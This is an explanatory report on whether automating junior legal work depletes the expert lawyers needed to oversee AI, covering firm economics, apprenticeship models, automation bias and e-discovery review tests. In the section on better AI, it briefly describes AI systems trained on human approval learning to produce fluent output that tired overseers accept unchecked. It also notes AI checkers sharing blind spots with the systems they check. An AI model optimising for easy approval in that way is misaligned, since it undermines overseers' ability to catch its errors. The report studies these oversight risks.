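# Does automating legal work erode the human ability to supervise AI?

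## How routine legal work trains lawyers, and why that matters for supervising AI

Lawyers learn most of their trade after law school, by working for other lawyers. At firms that serve large companies, new lawyers start as associates (salaried lawyers who are not partners) and spend their first few years on routine work, such as reading documents, checking contracts, looking up case law, and writing first drafts for senior lawyers to correct. AI systems now do much of this work. If associates learn by doing it, firms that hand it to AI may, some years later, have too few lawyers who can tell when AI has got the law wrong.

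People in the legal profession have started to worry openly about this. In *If AI does the junior work, how do we develop Australia’s future senior lawyers?*, Ng (2026) asks what happens as AI gets better at the work firms relied on to train juniors. In *The training crisis* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that everyone competing in the legal market is using up the supply of capable people the profession needs.

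The question reaches beyond law, because human oversight is the usual safeguard against an AI system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) states that using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. The American Bar Association's model conduct rules have the same gap. According to Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, they impose duties of competence and supervision but assume that the profession will keep producing people able to meet them.

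### What junior lawyers did all day

The largest block of routine work came from lawsuits. In American litigation, each side must hand over the documents the other side asks for. Lawyers call the search through electronic records e-discovery. In document review, reviewers go through the emails and spreadsheets, decide which are responsive (within the request), and hold back any that are privileged, such as a client's confidential exchanges with its own lawyers.

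Document review is expensive. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras for the research institute RAND, collected data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73 percent of what the companies spent on producing electronic documents. The companies were not a representative sample, so the figure may not hold for other litigants. By the most optimistic claims, a reviewer can get through 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds.

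Work on business deals was similar. In due diligence, before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts and leases for terms that could hurt the buyer, such as a clause that lets a key supplier end its contract if the company is sold. Contract review is a more routine version of this work, in which a junior compares a proposed contract with the terms the client normally accepts. Juniors also wrote research memos, which answer a legal question using statutes and past cases, and first drafts of contracts, briefs and motions (formal requests to a judge).

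Routine legal work trained juniors because senior lawyers corrected it. In the loop Cline describes, a junior drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the junior revises it. The junior also picks up tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. A senior litigator may know, for instance, which of two sound arguments a particular judge will prefer. Many firms offered little other teaching. The lawyer Jordan Teague, in Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026), recalls that juniors would save an old document under a new name and revise it, so that the draft became "both the deliverable and the curriculum."

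### How firms earned money from it

Law firms sold their lawyers' time. Slides for Georgetown Law's *Working in a Law Firm* (2016) summarize the business as hours × rate = revenue and give an example. If 50 partners each want $1 million a year, the firm needs $50 million in profit. With 200 lawyers, each must bring in $250,000 of profit, or $125 an hour at 2,000 hours a year. The firm therefore charges each lawyer's hourly cost plus $125.

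Nothing in that sum depends on how demanding the hour was. An hour of document review earned the same $125 as an hour of strategy, and the client who paid for it also paid for a little of the associate's education. Even so, a new lawyer was a slow investment. Managing partners of large firms reckon that it takes three to five years to break even on one, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *The Complex Conundrum of Cash and Lawyer Compensation*. (Who should carry that cost once clients stop paying for routine hours is a question that economists have begun to model.)

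Partners profit from having many associates working under them, which law firms call leverage. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) reports that at the average firm in the last quarter of 2025, associates worked 1.55 hours for every hour worked by equity partners, who own the firm. That was above the previous peak of 1.44, from 2008, and firms were still hiring. So AI had not emptied the associate ranks. But the ratio can't show what associates were doing, because an hour spent checking an AI draft counts the same as an hour spent writing a draft.

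### Much of the reading had already left

Even before generative AI, some of this work was done by people who were not future partners. *Outsourcing document review* (Algieri and Coppola, 2018) tells the history from the point of view of QuisLex, a company that sells review services. At first associates did the reviewing, which meant they came to trial knowing the facts of the case well. In the early 2000s, as the volume of electronic documents grew and clients looked for cheaper review, firms hired "staff attorneys" at lower rates, typically with no path to partnership. A few firms opened centres in places like Belfast and Wheeling, West Virginia. Staffing agencies supplied temporary contract lawyers as first-level reviewers, who make the first decision on each document. By the late 2000s companies were also sending reviews to India, the Philippines and South Africa.

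Document review moved from associates to contract lawyers because contract lawyers were much cheaper. Associates had once billed $300 an hour for it, according to Above the Law's *The Biggest Wastes Of Money In Document Review*, while contract lawyers rarely earned more than a tenth of that.

One of those contract lawyers, David Lola, reviewed documents for the firm Skadden Arps at $25 an hour and sued for overtime pay, which American law does not guarantee to people practising law. Lola said the job involved no law, only looking for search terms, sorting documents into categories other people had chosen, and drawing black boxes over passages to redact. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. The judges wrote that, on a fair reading of the complaint, Lola "provided services that a machine could have provided" (ABA Journal, *Document review arguably 'devoid of legal judgment,'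 2nd Circuit says*). Both sides had agreed in court that someone whose tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law (extract in Above the Law, *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*). But the court had to accept Lola's account as true at that stage, and it did not find that document review in general takes no judgment.

This market still exists. ComplexDiscovery's *The Human Core of eDiscovery Review Services* surveyed hourly prices for human reviewers in the summer of 2025 and found many above $40 for on-site work. When AI takes over first-level review, it often displaces people whom no firm was preparing for partnership, so the loss of training is smaller than it looks. Some training is probably still lost, because associates often wrote the reviewers' guidelines, trained them and monitored their accuracy, which gave the associates practice in supervision.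 Outsourcing also mostly left associates with the drafting and research, which many of them preferred, whereas generative AI does that work too.

### What it takes to check a machine

A field's oversight capacity is the number of people able to judge AI output in it, how well they judge it, and the time they have to do so. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) apply the term to research on AI itself and define it more broadly, including monitoring tools as well as people. They compare it with oversight demand, the amount of checking the work needs. A law firm could keep all its experts and still fall behind if AI drafts arrive faster than they can read them. Chan and colleagues also warn against confusing capacity with the oversight that actually happens, since an organisation with able staff may skip the check to save money.

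Skill alone doesn't guarantee a good check either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. In the research that Gan and Gan summarise, people miss problems that an imperfect aid fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. Both experts and beginners do this, and training has not prevented it. A lawyer with automation bias might be able to recognise a bad precedent but never look it up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight required of them, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

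AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not reliably judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. The researchers who framed the problem had in mind output that people could not understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of output will overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too hard to understand. This seems the more immediate danger in law, where a partner may be able to follow any one AI memo but have no time to read the four hundred that came in this month.

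### Three ways to run short of experts

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A litigator with twenty years' experience, for example, might lose research skills after letting software do the research for the last five. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both ideas together, along with mis-skilling, in which people learn a machine's errors as if they were knowledge. Capacity also falls if fewer people enter the profession, however good each of them is. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations in complex professions generally cut junior posts because AI can do parts of a beginner's job, which saves money now but leaves them short of senior people later.

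These losses appear at different times. Deskilling could show up within months, and practice may reverse it. Never-skilling might go unnoticed until lawyers who never learned the skills have to supervise someone, perhaps a decade later. Cline adds that AI seems to improve the weakest performers' work the most, which hides the problem for as long as they use it. Quinn (2026) argues in *AI In Dental Education* that never-skilling is especially bad for oversight because someone without the basic knowledge has no independent way to test a plausible answer. Quinn acknowledges that the argument is still theoretical, supported only by early signals from outside clinical settings.

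Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, long before generative AI. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), she wrote that automated systems of the day relied on monitoring by people who had once done the job by hand and had skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have."

Studies that measure different losses support different conclusions. If experienced doctors get worse after years with an AI tool, that is evidence of deskilling, but it leaves open whether beginners would have failed to learn. A drop in hiring is evidence only about how many people are hired.

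### The argument in five claims

Legal automation would erode the supervision of AI in the way people fear only if all of the following are at least partly true.

1. AI takes over routine legal work. Tests of software against lawyers show whether it can, and surveys and hiring data give some idea of whether firms let it.
2. That work taught lawyers something they needed. Experiments on law students come closest to testing this, although a few hours in a study are a poor stand-in for years as an associate.
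3. Without the work, fewer or weaker experts emerge. Economic models work out when firms would stop training people. Deskilling studies in medicine, aviation and programming show how skills fare when a machine takes over the practice, and hiring data show how many beginners get a start. A direct test would follow new lawyers from their first job to seniority, which takes many years.
4. Supervising AI needs those experts. Court records show how lawyers' checking fails in practice. Experiments in which people or weaker models supervise a stronger one show how far a supervisor can get without matching expertise.
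5. Nothing else can replace them. This covers other ways of training people as well as machines that check machines, so the evidence is scattered. Gan and Gan stress that keeping the skill doesn't require keeping every task that once taught it. They cite medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has beaten traditional clinical training for specific skills. Whether exercises can reproduce the variety of cases in routine work is something they would assess task by task.

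Most of the disagreement concerns how much the old work taught, and how much expert checking AI will need in future.

### Was it ever good training?

Decent evidence suggests that mentoring was already poor years before ChatGPT. *Building a Better Bar*, an IAALS study, drew on 50 focus groups with 201 lawyers in 2019 and 2020. Most of the new lawyers described taking on substantial responsibility for clients with little or no supervision. One was given 40 cases on the first day and told "go." At a large firm, senior lawyers had a new colleague calculate the damages in an international arbitration and didn't review the result, which contained an error that reduced the client's award. The study underrepresents the largest firms, and focus groups can't yield percentages for a whole profession, but these accounts are very different from the picture of senior lawyers patiently marking up drafts.

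Teague's explanation is that teaching takes time firms could otherwise bill for, so feedback depended on who had an hour free. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, goes further and calls the fear for junior training a category error, because it confuses the tasks juniors do today with the reasons firms have juniors. Firms want extra capacity, more people checking the work and a supply of future seniors, and Martin argues that none of these requires busy work. Martin would have juniors learn by verifying and supervising AI output, and expects them to reach interesting work sooner.

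Cline objects that reviewing a document well requires the skill that drafting was supposed to build. An experienced lawyer notices a missing precedent because she once missed one herself and somebody corrected her. If Cline is right, Martin's training plan teaches skills in the wrong order. But the objection rests on theories of learning and needs testing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Martin expects some firms to remove the work that taught judgment without replacing it. Teague calls the old system inefficient and often accidental, but credits it with making juniors face real problems repeatedly. A lawyer with 40 cases and no instructions presumably learns something too, though partly through mistakes that harm clients. The evidence of bad mentoring is therefore a reason to expect a smaller loss from automation, and it also lowers the standard a replacement has to meet.

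### Will better AI need the checking?

The other doubt is whether overseeing AI will be as hard in the future as it is now. Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could make oversight easier: more capable AI may make fewer errors than people do, free experts' time for checking, and speed up the development of automated oversight tools. Today's associates will be senior partners in the late 2030s, when error rates may differ from today's.

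Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue against a strong form of this view, that alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) will make human oversight obsolete. They reply partly that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, but that kind of reply quickly becomes outdated. Their better argument is that poor oversight can affect how AI systems are trained. Developers commonly train these systems on human approval, and tired or unskilled overseers tend to approve whatever is fluent and confident, so training can end up rewarding output that is easy to approve without careful checking. Weak oversight could then make the systems worse in the very ways that weak overseers miss.

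Gan and Gan argue that the better an automated checker is, the less reason an organisation has to keep its people in practice. In their model, an organisation catches 99.3 percent of errors with the most informative checker and 86.8 percent with the least informative one. But with the most informative checker, the organisation sees no benefit in routine practice, so it catches only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0 percent if it had been using the least informative one. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real firms. The gap after a failure shrinks to 6 points within ten periods as people retrain, and access to a better checker reduces the lowest expected cost the organisation can achieve. An organisation might therefore be right to let its people's skills decline if failures are rare and do little damage.

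Much depends on the kind of work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted author or costly human checking. Legal work includes both kinds of task. A program can check whether a cited case exists, but so far it has taken someone who knows the area to judge whether the case supports the argument or whether the brief overlooked a better one. How many such people the profession needs will largely depend on how much of that judgment machines can take over.

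## Economic models of apprenticeship when machines do the junior work

Drafting a contract is a general skill, worth as much at a rival firm as at the firm that taught it. After one firm spends years training a graduate, a rival can skip that expense and hire the lawyer away with a higher salary. The economist Gary Becker concluded in the 1960s that firms therefore won't pay for general training, so either workers pay for it somehow or the economy gets too little of it.

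Law firms do poach trained lawyers. Shuchman, in *Big Law May Be Training AI Better Than Its Associates*, cites figures in which large American firms hired more lawyers from elsewhere than new entry-level lawyers last year, for the third time in five years. According to the essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, firms need trained lawyers but would happily let someone else train them.

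Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms trained juniors in exchange for cheap work. A firm could bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for contract review. That more than covered the associate's salary, and the associate accepted lower pay at first in return for the training. If software reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in exchange for training. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano calls menial work a currency that AI devalues.

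The law professor Nik Guggenberger warns in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that automation also leaves juniors without material to train on. A government subsidy could replace the lost money, but juniors might still have nothing to practise on.

The old bargain had its own flaws. Garicano and Luis Rayo, of the Kellogg School of Management, modelled it in 2017. In their model, as *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) summarises it, a novice works for free in return for knowledge and can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. The master teaches slowly because a novice who learned everything in the first year would leave before the second. Drew Fudenberg and Rayo found in 2019 that the master's best contract also makes the novice work too hard and spend too long on menial tasks, so on this account some of the drudgery was what the novice gave in exchange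 for training.

### The floor and the ceiling

Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to their model in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the floor, the level of knowledge a junior needs before being any use to the firm, which makes juniors less worth training. It also raises the ceiling, the amount a fully trained lawyer can produce, which makes training them more worthwhile.

In the model, the expertise leverage ratio is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

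A simplified version of the model shows where the e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces X dollars a year, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The junior earns nothing during training and can quit at any point to live off what she knows. With s years of training left, the firm can have taught her only enough to produce X × e^(−rs) a year, because if she knew more, she would do better by quitting. The firm keeps everything she produces during training, so an apprenticeship of T years is worth T × X × e^(−rT) to it today. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work but forces it to start her at a lower level. The most profitable length for the firm is 1/r years, and the junior then starts out producing X/e a year, about 37 percent of an expert's output.

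AI disrupts this plan only if it has already reached that starting level, which happens when the ratio is below e. The firm then has to start the junior at a higher level, so it has less left to teach her in exchange for her work. If the ratio is above e, the firm can run the same apprenticeship as before.

### Two law firms

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a law firm but gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. At each of two firms, a fully trained associate using AI produces $900,000 a year, and the discount rate is 20 percent.

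At the first firm, AI sorts documents well but drafts poorly. A junior just skilled enough to outperform it produces $250,000, so the ratio is 3.6 ($900,000 to $250,000). Even without AI, the firm would have started its juniors at an output of about $331,000 ($900,000 divided by e), so AI doesn't interfere with their training. Training lasts five years, and each junior is worth about $1.66 million to the firm in today's money.

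At the second firm, AI also drafts well, so a junior has to produce $500,000 to beat it, and the ratio is 1.8. Juniors start on advanced work, bill more from the outset and finish training in about three years. Each is worth about $1.47 million, only 11 percent less than at the first firm. The value falls much further as the ratio approaches one. At 1.2, training lasts eleven months and is worth $0.68 million, which might not cover the cost of recruiting someone and getting them started.

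So a ratio below e only removes a guarantee. Suppose an expert produced only $600,000 before AI. Training one was then worth $1.10 million, so the second firm is better off than before despite its low ratio. The slides for Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, state that apprenticeships are safe "only if" the ratio exceeds e, which is a stronger claim than the paper's result. They later describe the danger below e more carefully, as a risk of collapse, especially where onboarding costs are high.

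In this version of the model too, the junior at the second firm ends up knowing as much as the junior at the first, despite a shorter apprenticeship. This result depends on the assumption that a firm can teach as fast as it likes and goes slowly only by choice. If legal judgment takes eight years of cases to acquire, a three-year apprenticeship won't produce it, whatever the ratio.

Garicano told Epoch AI that nobody has measured the ratio in any profession. He agreed with the interviewer, Anson Ho, that an estimate made three years earlier would already have been useless. The definition has also changed. In an earlier abstract, Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's value by what AI produces without a novice, so anyone measuring the ratio will have to choose which definition to use.

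The ceiling may not keep rising. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI narrows the gap between novices and veterans so much that someone hired three months ago can match a seasoned professional. If that were true of everything lawyers do, the ratio would approach one and firms would have little reason to train anybody, though they would also have little need for veterans. Oversight has a problem if AI closes the gap on ordinary work but veterans remain much better at noticing when something is wrong, because clients might pay too little for that difference to keep the ratio up.

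### Which expert a junior learns from

Garicano and Rayo model one master and one apprentice. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models a whole economy in which every expert automates at once, and finds that expertise can decline even if no junior loses a job.

The model has overlapping generations of equal size. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and experts differ in skill. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so each expert who runs a project hires N − I novices. A novice who works beside an expert ends up with the same skill as that expert.

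There are as many experts as novices, and each working expert takes on N − I novices, so only a fraction 1/(N − I) of experts train anyone. These are the best experts, because novices will work for less to learn from someone better, and weaker experts can't match that offer and still make a profit.

Wages can't fall below zero, however, and novices have no savings and no way to borrow against what they will earn later. At the very top, experts already get their novices' labour for nothing and can't charge for the teaching on top of that. More people want these places than can have them. Ide notes that McKinsey accepts 0.6 percent of applicants, although he grants that firms also turn people away because they are looking for the most able. (He reads a wage of zero loosely, to include long hours for modest pay.)

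In an example with 120 experts, 120 novices and N − I equal to 6, the best 20 experts train every novice. Then machines learn to do two more tasks, and N − I falls to 4. The best 20 now have room for only 80 novices, so the other 40 go to the experts ranked 21st to 30th, who had no trainees before. Every novice still works beside an expert, but a third of them have a worse teacher than they would have had, and they will pass on what they learned to the next generation.

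Ide's formula for long-run growth is 1 + g = (N − I)^θ, where g is the growth of output per period, N is the number of novices per expert, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts stand further above the rest. His illustrations use θ = 0.5 and a discount factor for ten-year periods. With six novices per expert, those values break one of the model's conditions, because output would multiply by 2.45 every period, faster than people discount the future, and total welfare would be infinite. At θ = 0.2 the condition holds. Output then grows by 43 percent a decade before the change (6^0.2 = 1.43) and 32 percent after it (4^0.2 = 1.32), or about 3.6 percent and 2.8 percent a year.

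Automation still makes everyone richer at first. If machines are 10 percent more productive than novices at the two tasks, output is initially 67 percent higher, partly because of the machines and partly because ten more experts are in business. Slower growth cancels that gain after seven periods, or about seventy years. With the numbers in Ide's illustration, it takes about thirty years. Both estimates assume that AI improves once and nothing else changes for decades, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than of the size of the damage.

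Experts in the model may automate more than is good for society because wages have a floor. A top expert who replaces a novice with a machine counts the extra output but not the income the novice would have gone on to earn, because the wage floor kept the novice from paying her for it. Ide proves that automation lowers total welfare if people care enough about the future.

### When partners take on more work

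All this assumes that each expert runs one project. If automation frees enough time for experts to run more, the best ones might train more novices in total. In the example, an expert who needs four novices per project instead of six has to run one and a half projects to train as many people as before. With two projects she would train eight, and her skills would spread faster than they did before automation.

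Ide finds that this scale effect is outweighed in two situations. In one, the machines are only slightly better than the novices they replace, so they save the expert little time. In the other, the tasks that novices still do take up most of the expert's attention and slow the whole project, however good the machines are at the rest.

Law may be a poor candidate for the scale effect. In Ide's model, a machine needs less supervision than a novice on the same task because it is more productive. But a partner who must check an AI memo as carefully as an associate's saves no supervision time, even if the AI wrote it in a minute. Ide thinks payroll evidence on young workers so far fits displacement better than scale, but notes that the data don't include which firms or mentors those workers ended up with.

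Technology can also create junior work. Ide's example is the spreadsheet, which eliminated clerical arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to standardise and formulas to audit. If AI creates enough new junior tasks, the best experts hire more novices and growth speeds up.

### Too few people to check the work

Experts matter in Ide's model because of what they produce, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) focuses more on what they can check. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of having a person verify the result, which falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, machines can cheaply do more work that nobody can afford to check.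 A firm that skips the check keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk.

They expect the supply of checkers to shrink just as this happens. Their "missing junior loop" is the familiar worry that a profession which automates its routine work stops replacing its experts. Their "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. A partner who corrects an AI system's draft leases may be supplying the examples that will train a system to do the work without her. She still has reason to correct them, because the corrections are valuable now.

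Whether the codifier's curse damages oversight depends on what the system learns. If it learns all of the partner's judgment, the profession keeps the skill even though it loses a job. The danger is that the system learns only the parts of her judgment that appear in marked-up drafts, and the firm assumes it has learned the rest.

Catalini and colleagues think that relying on AI to check AI produces false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose an AI drafter gets one clause in twenty wrong, and a second AI catches nine errors in ten. If the two make mistakes independently, one clause in two hundred will contain an error that the checker missed. But if both misread a statute in the same way, the checker will approve all the clauses that depend on that misreading, and its approval will make a human less likely to review them. How often AI systems share errors is an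 empirical question, better answered by experiments with AI-assisted judging than by an economic model.

The paper assumes, rather than demonstrates, that automating junior work destroys expertise, because it treats expertise as something people build through routine work. It also suggests that practicing on AI-generated exercises could help people become experts sooner. If the exercises work as well as hoped, the loss of training from junior work may be temporary.

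### How long a shortage takes to appear

None of these models predicts when a shortage of supervisors would occur, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate the delay. Suppose 1,000 lawyers enter a field every year, and all of them become supervisors after eight years, supervise for 25 years, and then retire. The field has a steady 25,000 supervisors. This year, intake falls by 30 percent, to 700.

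| Years from now | Supervisors if intake stays at 700 | Supervisors if intake returns to 1,000 in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 13 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| 18 | 22,000 | 22,600 |
| 33 | 17,500 | 22,600 |
| 41 | 17,500 | 25,000 |

The number of supervisors stays the same for eight years, then falls by 300 a year. That is a little over 1 percent, which a busy profession could easily overlook. The drop reaches the full 30 percent in year 33. If firms restore hiring to its old level in year eight, the number still falls until year 16, because the new recruits also take eight years to become supervisors. Garicano's guess in the interview with Epoch AI, that experts able to supervise AI might be missing in ten or fifteen years, is about right for this example.

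A fall in the number of supervisors causes a shortage only if the need for checking doesn't fall as much. If the AI output that needs expert review grows by 5 percent a year, there will be 48 percent more of it by year eight, before the cut in hiring has reduced the number of supervisors. If better AI instead halves the need for checking, 17,500 supervisors will be plenty. Over the first couple of decades in this example, demand for checking matters more than the 30 percent cut in hiring.

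### Who else could pay

If firms won't feel the shortage for eight years, they have little reason to pay for training now. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight that trainees could promise to work for lower pay for an extended period after training, or that governments could offer grants or loans. He acknowledges that these options are expensive, either for the apprentice or for society. The trainees' promise to stay is also hard to enforce, since their freedom to leave caused the problem in the first place.

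Garicano doubts that private lenders or investors will fund the training. A bank can't repossess legal judgment from a borrower who defaults. Someone who has sold a share of their future earnings has less reason to work hard. Professional football is an exception because a club that has trained a player can collect a transfer fee when the player moves, but law has no equivalent.

Public money is easier to arrange. Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgment, according to Silicon Continent. A firm that pays a junior $100,000 could get up to $90,000 back, which might preserve the job even if AI did most of the work. But tacit knowledge is very hard for an outsider to verify, which is why nobody will lend against it. A certifying agency can confirm that a junior attended the training much more easily than it can confirm that a partner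 taught her anything. Garicano also proposes consortiums in which competing firms share the cost of training, which would make poaching less of a problem among members, though outside firms could still hire away the juniors they train.

Ide would subsidize junior posts with good mentors, and considers taxing or limiting tools that automate entry-level work where there is evidence that the tools do enough harm. A tax reduces output today. It could also fall on tools that don't harm juniors, or that free partners to take on more juniors.

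Regulators can get apprenticeship rules wrong even with good intentions. In 2003 the body that accredits American medical residencies capped residents' work at an average of 80 hours a week. Rayo's earlier work with Fudenberg predicts that hospitals will make up for the lost hours by lengthening residencies, and an article in Kellogg Insight reports that some are doing so. Rayo recommends limiting weekly hours and total length together.

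Rayo would prefer universities to bring graduates above AI's level before they start work. Students would then pay the tuition and put in the time. Garicano warns that any plan has to allow for AI continuing to improve. A four-year degree designed around what AI could do when the student enrolled may be out of date by graduation.

### Do juniors learn from the routine work?

All these models assume that juniors gain expertise by doing routine work beside experts. There is better evidence for the benefit of working beside experts than for the benefit of routine work. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and a later return to the office at a large company to study young software engineers. Those who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were more likely to hire them away. He also cites Oyer, who found that new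 economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Both findings suggest that where and with whom people start matters. Neither isolates the effect of doing routine work, and Oyer's doesn't isolate the effect of mentors either, because better institutions also offer other advantages.

In the essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Wilkins openly doubts the training value of dull tasks. He observes that nobody has ever shown that tired associates learn to recognise a privileged document well by reading documents at three in the morning. Ide's appendix allows for this possibility. If some routine tasks involve no real contact with the expert, automating them loses no knowledge, and may even help by freeing the expert to train more people. The harm therefore depends on whether a firm automates tasks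 that involve that contact, such as marking up a junior's memo, or tasks that mostly don't, such as sorting ten thousand emails.

Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) describes a different loss from Ide's. It argues that firms are still competing for juniors, but that unless firms intervene, the same number of juniors will do less of the work they used to learn from. This loss can't occur in Ide's basic model, which assumes for simplicity that any novice with a job learns everything her mentor knows. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A junior whose AI system does all the drafting may learn far less than her mentor knows, but an expert with four novices instead of six has 50% more time for each and may teach them better.

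The models' treatment of wages also fits law poorly. They assume juniors have so little money that they can offer only their work. Associates at large firms earn salaries, so firms could respond to AI by cutting pay before they stopped hiring, which they couldn't do if wages were already zero. How far they can cut depends on recruits' other options.

The models also rank AI and people on a single scale of skill, with AI rising from the bottom. A person has to be better than AI to correct it, and Garicano calls the level above AI's the supervision threshold. But AI often does hard things well and easy things badly. When Ho raised this in the interview, Garicano conceded that if AI did all the difficult work and anybody could fix the rest, "this would be a different world". In that world a junior could catch some of AI's mistakes on the first day, and firms might train people by having them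 review its output, as Garicano suggests. Cline's objection that reviewing well takes the skill that drafting was supposed to build still applies.

Roberts and Wilkins take seriously the main alternative, which is practice without clients. Simulations could put a junior through hundreds of negotiations in the time it takes to sit in on a few. They doubt that this is enough, because people concentrate differently when a client's money is at stake, and they note that pilots train in simulators but still fly as co-pilots before they take command. But co-pilots don't have to do paperwork to qualify for that role. If junior lawyers likewise don't need to do routine work before learning alongside partners, firms could automate much of their document review without losing expertise, provided that juniors still spent time with partners and someone paid for it.

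## Tests of automated document review in e-discovery

Document review is easier to test than most legal work because, in principle, each document is either responsive or not, so researchers can count how many a reviewer gets right. Since the 1980s, they have tested search engines, then software that learns from lawyers' decisions, and now generative AI. The results show how much of the work machines can take over, and how easily a supervisor can think a review has gone well when it hasn't.

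### How to score a review

Suppose a lawsuit involves 1,000 documents, of which 100 are responsive. A review marks 120 documents as responsive and gets 80 of those right. It sets aside the other 880, including the 20 responsive documents it missed. Lawyers describe the result with three fractions:

- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents = 80 ÷ 100 = 80 percent
- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ all documents marked responsive = 80 ÷ 120 = 67 percent
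- Elusion = responsive documents set aside ÷ all documents set aside = 20 ÷ 880 = 2.3 percent

Poor recall deprives the other side of evidence, and poor precision harms the client by handing over private documents the other side had no right to see. Reviewers can usually improve recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse, by marking more or fewer of the doubtful documents as responsive. Elusion can look reassuringly low even when recall is very poor, because most of the documents a review sets aside are irrelevant. If this review had found only 40 of the 100 responsive documents, elusion would still be under 7 percent.

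Calculating any of the three fractions requires knowing which documents are responsive, and people often disagree about that. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marked responsive. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) collects the early figures. When Ellen Voorhees had professional searchers judge the same documents, any two of them overlapped by 42 to 49 percent. Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two professional teams re-review 5,000 documents from a merger investigation, and the teams overlapped by 28 percent with each other and about 16 percent with the original production.

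A review's score therefore depends heavily on whose judgment counts as correct. One of Roitblat's teams had a recall of 77 percent if a senior lawyer's rulings set the standard, and 49 percent if the original production did. (The senior lawyer ruled only where the two teams disagreed, which helped both teams' scores.)

### The 2011 comparison

Grossman, a litigator, and Cormack, a computer scientist, wanted to know whether lawyers who read every document do better than lawyers who let software choose what they read, which is a form of technology-assisted review (TAR). They used data from a 2009 exercise run by an American government institute. The organisers wrote a mock lawsuit and seven requests for documents, and gave competing teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company.

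Grossman and Cormack looked at two teams, the search company H5 and Cormack's own group at the University of Waterloo, which together completed five of the requests. The Waterloo group first searched for responsive documents by hand. Its software learned from those decisions and scored every remaining document. People then read the highest-scoring ones, spending about three seconds on each. On average, the two teams read 1.9 percent of the collection per request.

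For comparison, Grossman and Cormack estimated how law students and professional reviewers would have done on the whole collection, based on their decisions on a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. A senior lawyer made the final ruling on any decision that a team appealed.

| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, TAR / manual | Precision, TAR / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Law students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% |
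| Accounting-rule transactions | Law students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% |

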